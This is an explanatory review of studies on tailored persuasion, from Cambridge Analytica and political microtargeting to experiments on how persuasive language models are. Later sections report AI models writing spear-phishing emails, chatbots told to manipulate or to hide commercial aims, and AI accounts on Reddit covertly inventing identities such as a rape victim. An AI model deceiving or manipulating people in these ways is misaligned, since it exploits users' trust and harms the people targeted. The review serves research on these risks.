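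The ICO (2020) described the process in its final letter to Parliament. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, created a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, and the app also collected data about their friends. Facebook estimated that this included up to 87 million people in total. Kogan used the quiz answers and Likes to predict personality traits, and his company supplied data on about 30 million American voters. Cambridge Analytica matched these people by name, date of birth and location to records it had bought elsewhere. It then predicted their party loyalty, among other things, and grouped similar people so that campaigns could aim advertisements at them.

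The company used mostly ordinary methods. It downloaded free, widely used software and tried various standard models to see which predicted best. In its marketing material, it claimed to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. In 2015 its voter files had about 50 data points per person, and its psychological profiles covered 30 million people with 10 data points each.

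The ICO also thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data the company had used to build the models. This is a common problem, because a model can learn accidental patterns in its original data that don't hold for other people. Some of the company's staff doubted its methods were reliable and worried about the gap between what it told the public and what it could do. In the worked example, tailoring was worse than a single good message once a third of the guesses were wrong. The ICO didn't estimate how often Cambridge Analytica guessed wrong, but unreliable personality scores could easily have made its messages less persuasive.

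The investigators suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data in the 2016 presidential election, but they couldn't determine which data, if any, went into a particular campaign. They found that the company had not taken part in Britain's referendum on EU membership, apart from some early enquiries involving UK Independence Party membership data. Kogan's data couldn't have helped there anyway, because he had supplied data about American voters.

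None of this shows whether the advertisements changed any votes. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had written two years earlier that we may never know whether anyone was unknowingly influenced in either vote, as the Society for Computers and Law reported in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018). A parliamentary committee called targeting that plays on voters' fears "more invasive than obviously false information". Someone could agree with that judgement and still doubt that the targeting works.

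*Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of other targeted advertisements from 2016, which discouraged voting and were aimed mainly at particular demographic groups. People who saw the advertisements were less likely to vote. They hadn't chosen to see them, which removes one source of bias, but the advertisers had chosen whom to target. If the advertisers picked people who were already wavering about whether to vote, turnout among those people would have been lower anyway.

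### One characteristic or several

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared targeted political messages with the best single message, which is the comparison a campaign should care about. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed over 23,000 Americans either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements about it. The policy was either a universal basic income or the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill. The researchers used the results to identify the advertisement that worked best overall and to train a model that predicted which one would work best for a given kind of person.

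They then randomly assigned over 5,000 new participants to get the basic information, the best advertisement overall, one chosen at random, or one chosen by the model. The model used between one and four characteristics of each participant, such as party, age or moral values. With one characteristic, the targeted advertisements changed support for the policy by 70% more than the best single advertisement did, and using more characteristics did not increase this advantage.

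The researchers assigned people at random, which avoids the platform problem in the Facebook studies. The 70% gain is far more than the 14% in the worked example, which suggests that people differed a good deal in what persuaded them. But most of the gain came from immigration, where targeting was over twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to *Political micro-targeting* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The gain on basic income was presumably much smaller.

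At least on immigration, the best general advertisement hadn't reached any limit set by the speaker's status, because choosing an advertisement to suit each person persuaded people more. A campaign that tested only general messages could have mistaken the effect of the best one for the most it could achieve.

The extra characteristics may have failed to help because people who share a party don't differ much in what persuades them on these issues. The researchers may also have had too little data to find the differences. Suppose they tested ten advertisements per policy and split people by one characteristic with two values. They would have to estimate 20 averages, each from about 575 people if they divided 11,500 people evenly. With a standard deviation of 25 points, each average would have a standard error of about one point. With four such characteristics, there would be 160 averages,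 each from about 72 people, and the standard error would rise to about three points. That would be too imprecise to detect most of the differences between advertisements. A statistical model can reduce this error by assuming that small groups resemble each other, but the result is then hardly microtargeting. More personal data is useful to a campaign only if it also has enough test results to learn how that data relates to what persuades people.

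A second experiment used targeting to choose which political issue to talk to each person about. Gilbert + Tobin report that this was no better than showing everyone a single advertisement that had done well in testing, but that both were clearly better than showing people untested advertisements. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaign staff are bad at guessing how an advertisement will affect people unlike themselves, and so probably pass over many of their more persuasive ones. For a campaign that relies on its staff's instincts, testing a few general messages is probably a better first investment than buying personal data.

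Political campaigns also find it harder than companies to learn from their mistakes. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling widgets on Facebook can see whether someone bought one and keep improving its targeting. A campaign rarely finds out what a particular voter came to think or how they voted.

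## Tailoring by language models

A language model can write a different message for every recipient at almost no cost, which leaflet printers and advertising agencies could not do, but it still has to work out what would persuade each person. In the largest set of experiments so far, models that had information about the person they were talking to were about half a point more persuasive, on a 0–100 scale, than the same models without it. Some smaller experiments reported much bigger gains, often because they did not compare tailored messages with a good general message from the same model.

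### Ratings and opinions in the 2024 studies

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the first, participants compared two iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3, one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". People tended to prefer the advertisement that matched their personality. The same was true for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. In a second experiment, telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities made no clear difference.

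These two experiments did not include an iPhone advertisement written for a general audience. Comparing the message that suits someone best with the one that suits them worst makes the benefit of tailoring look as large as possible. Participants also rated how effective the advertisements were, which is not the same as being persuaded by them.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has both of these problems. GPT-3 and ChatGPT each rewrote real British political advertisements to appeal to people either high or low in openness, and participants rated their persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Ratings of ChatGPT's versions fell by about 0.03 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the advertisement's. Ratings of GPT-3's versions fell by 0.01 points, which could have been due to chance. The effect was larger for the original, human-written advertisements,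 at 0.07 to 0.08 points.

The paper also estimates that a good match would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. This figure comes from a simulation that counts someone as persuaded if they rate an advertisement above the middle of the scale, so it isn't an estimate of changed votes. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that people still rated matched advertisements higher despite pop-up warnings.

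Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made a fairer comparison by testing tailored messages against a general message from the same model. GPT-4 wrote each tailored message on the spot, using the participant's details. According to Jones and Bergen, it received up to seven demographic and three political details, and its messages raised agreement by around 6% compared with a control group. Giving it more details about the recipient did not make the messages more persuasive. Jones and Bergen also describe an earlier experiment in which models wrote arguments while playing supporters of different parties. The arguments were equally persuasive whether or not the model's assigned party matched the reader's.

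Teeny and Matz objected that this doesn't show that AI can't tailor messages well. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed, since they had tried only one model and one way of instructing it, and had relied mainly on demographic details. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got much the same result on controversial American issues. Neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a general message.

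### Debating GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Francesco Salvi and three co-authors, 2025) reports the best-known positive result. The 900 American participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. They then debated GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes, arguing a side assigned regardless of their own view. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was also told to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.

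The table shows how the odds of agreeing more with the opponent afterwards compared with the odds for people who debated a human without personal details:

| Opponent | Difference in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

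News reports and later papers often say that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. This is the 81.2% in another form, because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. Suppose you pick one person who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details, and one who debated a human without such details. If one of the two moved further towards their opponent, there is a 64.4% chance that it was the person who debated GPT-4. This excludes ties, which are probably common on a five-point scale. So the figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 64% of people's minds or won 64% of its debates. The confidence interval for the odds implies a range of 56% to 72%.

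The 81.2% figure compares an AI that had personal details with a human who didn't, so it doesn't measure the gain from tailoring alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) quotes it as the benefit of personalisation over a persuader without personal data, but doesn't mention that this persuader was human. Measuring the effect of the details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. Its odds ratios against the human were 1.812 with the details and 1.219 without. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.49, so the details raised the odds by about 49%. Starting from even odds, that is a rise to a probability of 60%, compared with 64% for an 81.2% increase.

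That would still be a large gain, but the evidence for it is weak. GPT-4 debated 150 times with the details and 150 times without, and the difference was only just significant (P = 0.04), so the confidence interval for the 49% must run from almost no increase in the odds to more than a doubling. The instruction to be convincing came only with the details, so it might account for some of the difference. The style of GPT-4's arguments hardly changed when it had the details. Salvi and his co-authors suspect that it raised different issues instead, but they did not test this.

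The debate format probably mattered too. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal details, people tended to move away from their opponent's position and towards the side they had spent ten minutes defending. Tomaino's experiments suggest that arguing for a position strengthens people's belief in it. GPT-4 may therefore have succeeded with personal details partly by preventing this effect, and that would matter less in an ordinary conversation where nobody has a side to defend.

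### Personal data across 19 models

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring on a much larger scale. In their three studies, 42,357 British people took part a total of 76,977 times. Each participant rated a political statement and explained their rating in writing. Most then discussed it with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The statements covered 707 issues.

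The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. The simplest was to add the participant's starting rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. They also trained some models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine other personal details, such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

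Their third method used a reward model, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the main model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. In some conversations the reward model could use the participant's personal information to score the drafts.

Averaged over all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5. No method added more than one point in any of the studies. The table compares this with other changes to the models:

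| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, openly available models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

According to the paper's summary, training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive. That maximum comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points with a reward model, so comparing it with the average gain from personalisation is a little unfair. With commercial models, the reward model added hardly more than personalisation did. But the companies' own training can matter a great deal. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version, about eight times the average gain from personalisation.

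Most of what made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. When the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A version of Llama told to make things up produced slightly more false claims and was, if anything, less persuasive. Models that produce as many supporting facts as they can probably run out of true ones.

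Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive AI could be when combining the best model, training, instructions and personal information. The conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points. A limit of 20 points on how far a stranger can move someone would therefore be too low, at least with people who start out opposed. Personal information contributed little to these effects. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

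### Donation appeals, advertisements and heart rates

Newer studies have looked at money, shopping and physiological signals. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed each participant six posts of up to 280 characters, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. One post from each source was general, one was tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to someone who differed from the reader in all four. Participants could split a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

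In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise measurably more in donations than general ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, almost a quarter more than the 11.1% that general posts received. Wrongly tailored posts received 11.0%, about the same as general ones. The gain from correct tailoring in the second experiment is an average over the AI's posts and posts that people had written for readers like themselves, so it may be partly due to the human writers.

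Ratings of the AI's posts showed a more consistent pattern. In the second experiment, readers rated its tailored and general posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but its wrongly tailored posts less persuasive (4.55). The results were similar in the first experiment. Wrong tailoring did not significantly change the ratings of human-written posts. Perhaps GPT-4.5 followed the profiles more closely than the human writers did, so a young, left-wing atheist who received a post meant for an old, religious conservative would have noticed the mistake.

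*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by AI with ones written by people, but did not test tailored advertisements against general ones. When both wrote for readers high in openness or neuroticism, participants chose the AI's advertisements 51.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. In a separate experiment, the advertisements were meant to appeal to everyone through principles such as authority and scarcity, and participants chose the AI's versions 59.1% of the time. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the AI's advertisements could evidently beat the human ones without being tailored to their readers.

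Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested tailoring to signals that people can't easily control. Their 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, GPT-4 Turbo received these measurements with every reply. In the first two of their four conversations, when participants didn't know this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale if it had the measurements. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its position when it had the measurements than when it didn't (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

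On a 0–100 scale that would be a gain of nine or ten points, about twenty times what personal information added in the British studies. There are reasons to doubt it. The estimate is very imprecise because the study had only 24 people, and the measurements came with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, with a question mark in 68% of its replies instead of 92%, and people might have found statements more convincing than questions. Wei and colleagues could have tested whether the measurements themselves mattered by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate.

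### Traits and reasons

Nearly all of these studies tailored messages to people's traits. An AI can also respond to the reasons a person gives for a belief, which seems more promising.

Suppose a woman thinks it is 80% likely that the moon landings were fake, mainly because the flag seems to wave in the films. Her odds are 4 to 1, and without the flag they would be 1 to 2, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of 8 for her. If an AI explains that a rod held the flag out and that it swung because the astronauts were twisting the pole, the ratio falls to 1 and her belief falls to 33%. An AI that knew only that she was 60, religious and conservative might write a moving message about American courage. She might like it, but it would leave the flag unexplained. A general message about the landings would help only if it happened to mention the flag.

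In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted for two months, according to Caffier and colleagues. Many people had assumed that such believers were nearly impossible to persuade. In a 2026 study, Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it.

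These experiments don't show how much of the effect came from answering each person's own reasons. The control group in 2024 discussed an unrelated topic, so a good general case against the theory might have worked nearly as well. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers removed the personalisation and found broad arguments just as effective.

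In the first of the British studies, the personal information given to the model was the participant's written explanation and starting rating. Providing it added 0.6 points in the largest group, which had over 25,000 conversations, and almost nothing in two smaller groups. These results don't show that answering a person's reasons is ineffective, because a model without the written explanation could still learn those reasons in conversation. The comparison measured only the value of knowing them a few minutes earlier.

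In the same studies, conversations had larger effects than fixed messages. A 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with it had an effect of about 9.0. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. Answering people's own reasons could explain part of this gain of roughly three points, but a conversation also lasts longer and contains more facts. A cleaner test would give a believer the replies that the AI had written to someone who held the same theory for different reasons. If those replies worked as well, answering the believer's own reasons would not matter much.

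### Why the results differ

The table sets out the studies that measured a gain from tailoring. For the GPT-4 debates it gives the comparison with GPT-4 itself.

| Study | Personal data | Comparison | Outcome | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first experiments | Personality | Advertisement for the opposite personality | Rated effectiveness | Preference for the match on three of four traits |
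| *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* | Openness | Less well matched advertisement | Rated persuasiveness, 1–5 | 0.03 points per standard deviation (ChatGPT) |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to ten demographic and political details | General message | Political agreement | None detected |
| Argyle and colleagues | Recipient's characteristics | General message | Political opinion | None clear |
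| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | Six demographic details | Same AI without them | Agreement, 1–5 | 49% higher odds |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more details | Same AI without them | Agreement, 0–100 | 0.4 points |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | General post | Share of a ten-cent bonus | None, then 2.6 percentage points |
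| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Same AI without them | Agreement, 1–7 | 0.57 points |

The two personality studies measured ratings and didn't compare tailored messages with a general one, so they don't really conflict with the null results. Of the other studies, the small ones found either a large gain from tailoring or none, and the largest found a small gain. Publication bias would be expected to produce this pattern if the true gain is small.

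The length of the conversation may also matter. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had to choose its points well. If each claim had a 10% chance of convincing a particular person, and knowing the person doubled this to 20%, tailoring six claims would raise the chance of success from 47% to 74%. With 25 claims, about as many as the newer GPT-4o made when told to use facts, tailoring would raise the chance only from 93% to nearly 100%. An AI that can make many points has less need to know which one matters to the person. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages and found no gain from tailoring.

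Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people mostly respond to the same messages in similar ways, which would leave little for tailoring to add. But Tappin and colleagues got a large gain from targeting advertisements about immigration, after testing which ones worked on which kinds of people. A language model that is told someone is 45 and votes Conservative usually has to guess which messages will persuade them, and its guess may be little better than a stereotype.

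The personalised reward model came closest to using test results, because it had learned from tens of thousands of earlier conversations which replies persuaded which people. In an average of the published estimates, weighted by precision, personal information added about 0.7 points where a reward model chose the replies and 0.4 points elsewhere. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if feedback matters more than personal data.

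In theory, tailoring can't do worse than a general message, because a persuader who knows something about you can always ignore it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* makes a similar point and argues that whether personalisation can help is therefore not a very interesting question. But real systems sometimes use information they should ignore, as the wrongly tailored donation appeals showed. Developers also can't rely on simulated users to show whether tailoring will work. The same survey describes a project in which simulations predicted that a personalised chatbot would lead people to behave in more environmentally friendly ways, but real people did not change their behaviour.

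If the British estimate is about right, tailoring does little to make up for a speaker's low standing. Credible sources had an advantage of roughly six to eight points among people who already had an opinion, while tailoring messages with personal information added less than half a point.

### Chat histories and long-term memory

A chatbot that someone uses every day has far more information about them than a questionnaire could collect. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT stores facts that users ask it to remember, and also saves, without being asked, details it rates as useful. Researchers have begun to use such histories to study persuasion. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses people's past writing to predict which arguments will change their view, and a covert experiment on Reddit also drew on users' posts. Predicting which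 argument will persuade someone is easier than persuading them, because it only requires picking the better of the existing arguments.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial of long-term memory. For five days in a row, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationship topics such as setting boundaries. One group's chatbot had a memory of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or see it as more competent. Closeness and perceived competence both grew over the five days in all three groups.

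Personalisation made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice at first, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the effect probably came from its instructions to personalise rather than its knowledge of people. With the questionnaire, the gap had roughly halved by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it presumptuous when a chatbot acts as if it knows them before they have got to know it.

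Two of the results are weak evidence that memory could matter more over time. After the five days, people whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions for using a household object, though no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal information also grew faster, which would give a persuader more information to use. Both effects were small, and the researchers did not correct these analyses for the number of outcomes they tested.

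The chatbot was giving advice and had no position to argue for, so the study doesn't show whether memory makes an AI more persuasive. Five days is also short compared with the months or years that some people have spent talking to the same chatbot. Over that time, an AI could learn which arguments had worked on a particular person, feedback that most of the tailoring experiments lacked. People might also come to trust the AI more as it gave them more useful advice. An experimenter could separate the effects of this learning and trust by letting people use the same chatbot for months, then deleting its memory for half of them, without telling them, before the chatbot tried to change their minds.

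## Attempts to manipulate individuals in trials and reported cases

In the British studies, personal information added less than half a point to the effect of an AI's political arguments. It seems to add more in fraud, because there it makes the sender seem familiar rather than strengthening an argument. For example, an email that mentions your current project and a colleague's name suggests that you and the sender work together. Much manipulation with AI makes an unknown speaker look like a trusted one in this way, so it is hard to separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of status.

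### Phishing emails

Phishing means sending messages disguised as coming from a legitimate sender, usually to get people to open a link or reveal a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing on 101 people from universities who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. An AI searched the web for each person in one group, found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases, and wrote each of them an email. In this group, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for an ordinary spam email.

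A year earlier, AI had done worse than people. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), 30–44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an established method. The later result suggests that AI had caught up, but each group had only about 25 people, so the true figure behind the 54% could be from about 34% to 74%.

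The 2024 trial doesn't show that the AI's emails worked because they were individually tailored. The human experts sent everyone in their group the same email, changing only the recipient's name. The email offered a collaboration with a supposedly esteemed researcher from a top university. It did as well as the AI's individual emails, perhaps because the researcher's prestige made up for the lack of personal detail, or because an offer that suits most academics was already tailored enough to the group.

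Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its security training. They report that personalised AI emails almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%. But most people who got a generic email were employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and such people might differ in how readily they click. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random selection of people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives the share of delivered emails that people clicked on:

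| Public information about the recipient | Personalised AI email | Generic email | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 5.5% | 7.2 |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 6.6% | 5.4 |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.5% | 0.9 |
| All | 10.4% | 5.9% | 4.5 |

On this comparison, personalised emails got nearly twice as many clicks, not three times as many. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6.8 points), but it nearly disappears among the people the AI had the most information about. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details when it had a long profile.

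A security researcher who used the same kind of information and spent seven minutes on each email got clicks from 24 of 99 people, so using the information better can make a large difference. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small AI models that ran on their own hardware, and today's best models would presumably do better. Even the small models had an advantage in scale, writing to 4,010 people for about $120. At their click rate, that would bring in roughly 400 clicks, compared with 24 from the researcher's 12 hours of work.

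The personal details may not explain the whole gain of 4.5 points. The AI also picked a sender to suit each person, such as a conference organiser for a researcher, whereas the generic emails were a password notice and a staff survey. A more plausible sender or a more interesting topic could explain some of the extra clicks.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 180 American workers each rated about eight phishing emails written by GPT-4o, knowing that the emails were fake. The workers said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases when GPT-4o had only their place of work, and in 43.0% when it also had their name, job title, duties, and the names of a coworker and a project. Real clicks might not follow the same pattern.

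The coworker's name may account for most of the effect of the added detail. In 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, a named sender mentioned the coworker, and people said they would click on 47.3% of these. The published percentages imply that people said they would click on only about 12 of the other 58, or 21%, which is a lower rate than for the least detailed emails. GPT-4o chose which emails mentioned the coworker, so the two sets may have differed in other ways.

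Wrong details made people suspicious. One participant, who never writes lesson plans, noticed that an email asked for them. In the testimony formula, a correct detail that few outsiders would know raises the reader's estimate of the sender's reliability, and a wrong one lowers it.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

A chatbot that recommends products needs no false identity, but it may have a motive that the customer doesn't know about. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, using either a search page or one of five recent AI models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so people choosing at random would pick a promoted book about 20% of the time. The last column gives the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were, counting people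 who noticed nothing as zero:

| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

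Listing the promoted books first made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade people added another 34 points. The warning and label reduced its success by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance, though the true reduction could be as large as 12. Evidently, people didn't have to think the chatbot was impartial to be persuaded by it. Hiding its intent made it less persuasive, presumably because it couldn't push as hard without people noticing.

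These choices had low stakes, and people are easy to steer when they don't much mind which book they get. Only about a third preferred the book they had chosen to a dollar. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. The experiment had no human bookseller for comparison, so it can't show whether being an AI made the chatbot more or less persuasive.

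In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative methods work better than ordinary advocacy. They asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided information. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim, such as getting them to put more money in the riskier of two funds. The researchers told the model to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency, in half of the conversations and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

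In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies were manipulative when it had been told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it hadn't. But the manipulative version was usually no better at changing people's minds or getting them to act. The clear exceptions were that it strengthened existing investment preferences and reversed preferences between supplements in more people. Both versions did better than the cards on most measures for policy and investment, so the conversation itself seems to have mattered more than the manipulation.

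People were less likely to change their minds when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Belief and behaviour did not always change together. In conversations about policy and health, Indian participants were more willing than the others to commit money, although fewer of them became more convinced. The researchers did not test companionship or romance, where guilt might work better than in conversations about investment funds.

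### The covert experiment on Reddit

Everyone in those chatbot experiments had agreed to take part in a study, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts without revealing that they were AI.

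The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the AI saw only the post. For personalised ones, it also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from the author's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had won deltas before. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these results:

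| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on past successes | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation made no detectable difference, but with only about 160 posts of each kind, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about seven points to a gain of nearly ten. The result fits the laboratory finding that personal data adds little to an argument.

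The AI's lead over human users is large, but the comparison is unfair. Human users chose which posts to answer instead of being assigned them at random, and may often have quickly written a line or two. The AI wrote 16 drafts for each post and used the one that another AI ranked highest. The researchers also left out 583 posts that later disappeared from the forum. If none of the people who wrote them had changed their minds, the AI's average success rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%, still more than twice the human rate. A delta is also a public courtesy on a forum for people who want to hear the other side. Nobody checked whether those who gave one still held their new view a month later.

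The AI accounts also made up life stories. Some posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity in the first person and 64.7% drew on supposed personal experience. Only 3.9% mentioned formal credentials. The accounts mostly claimed standing based on personal experience, which readers of an anonymous forum can't check.

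These claims may have helped the AI a good deal, but the experiment can't show whether they did, because nobody varied them at random. The released comments also aren't labelled by type of reply. The human users may have invented things too, though presumably less often.

The researchers argued that the study would have been impossible if they had disclosed the AI, and that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. Critics objected that nobody had consented and that the experiment broke the forum's rules. Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who worried that the forum's users would no longer trust that they were talking to other people. This loss of trust would harm the whole forum, including people the AI never answered.

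404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. The instructions to the AI that profiled users falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results.

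### Borrowed standing

An impersonator uses the standing of a real person. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Fraudsters had faked all of them with AI. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier message about a secret transaction, but was reassured by the call and transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

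The fraudsters didn't need unusually good arguments, since employees normally follow a finance chief's instructions. The only hard part was convincing the employee that the finance chief was speaking. Even if the strong claim is true, the limit depends on who the listener thinks is speaking, so an AI's lack of rank doesn't restrict it when nobody checks its identity.

This kind of fraud is older than deepfakes. Francia and colleagues note that business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as an executive or a supplier, has the highest median losses in the FBI's reports on internet crime. AI mainly adds the ability to fake a familiar voice or face, which people used to rely on to confirm who they were dealing with.

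The FBI also warned in May 2025 that people were impersonating senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, and in December it said the activity went back to at least 2023. In mid-2025, someone posing as Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

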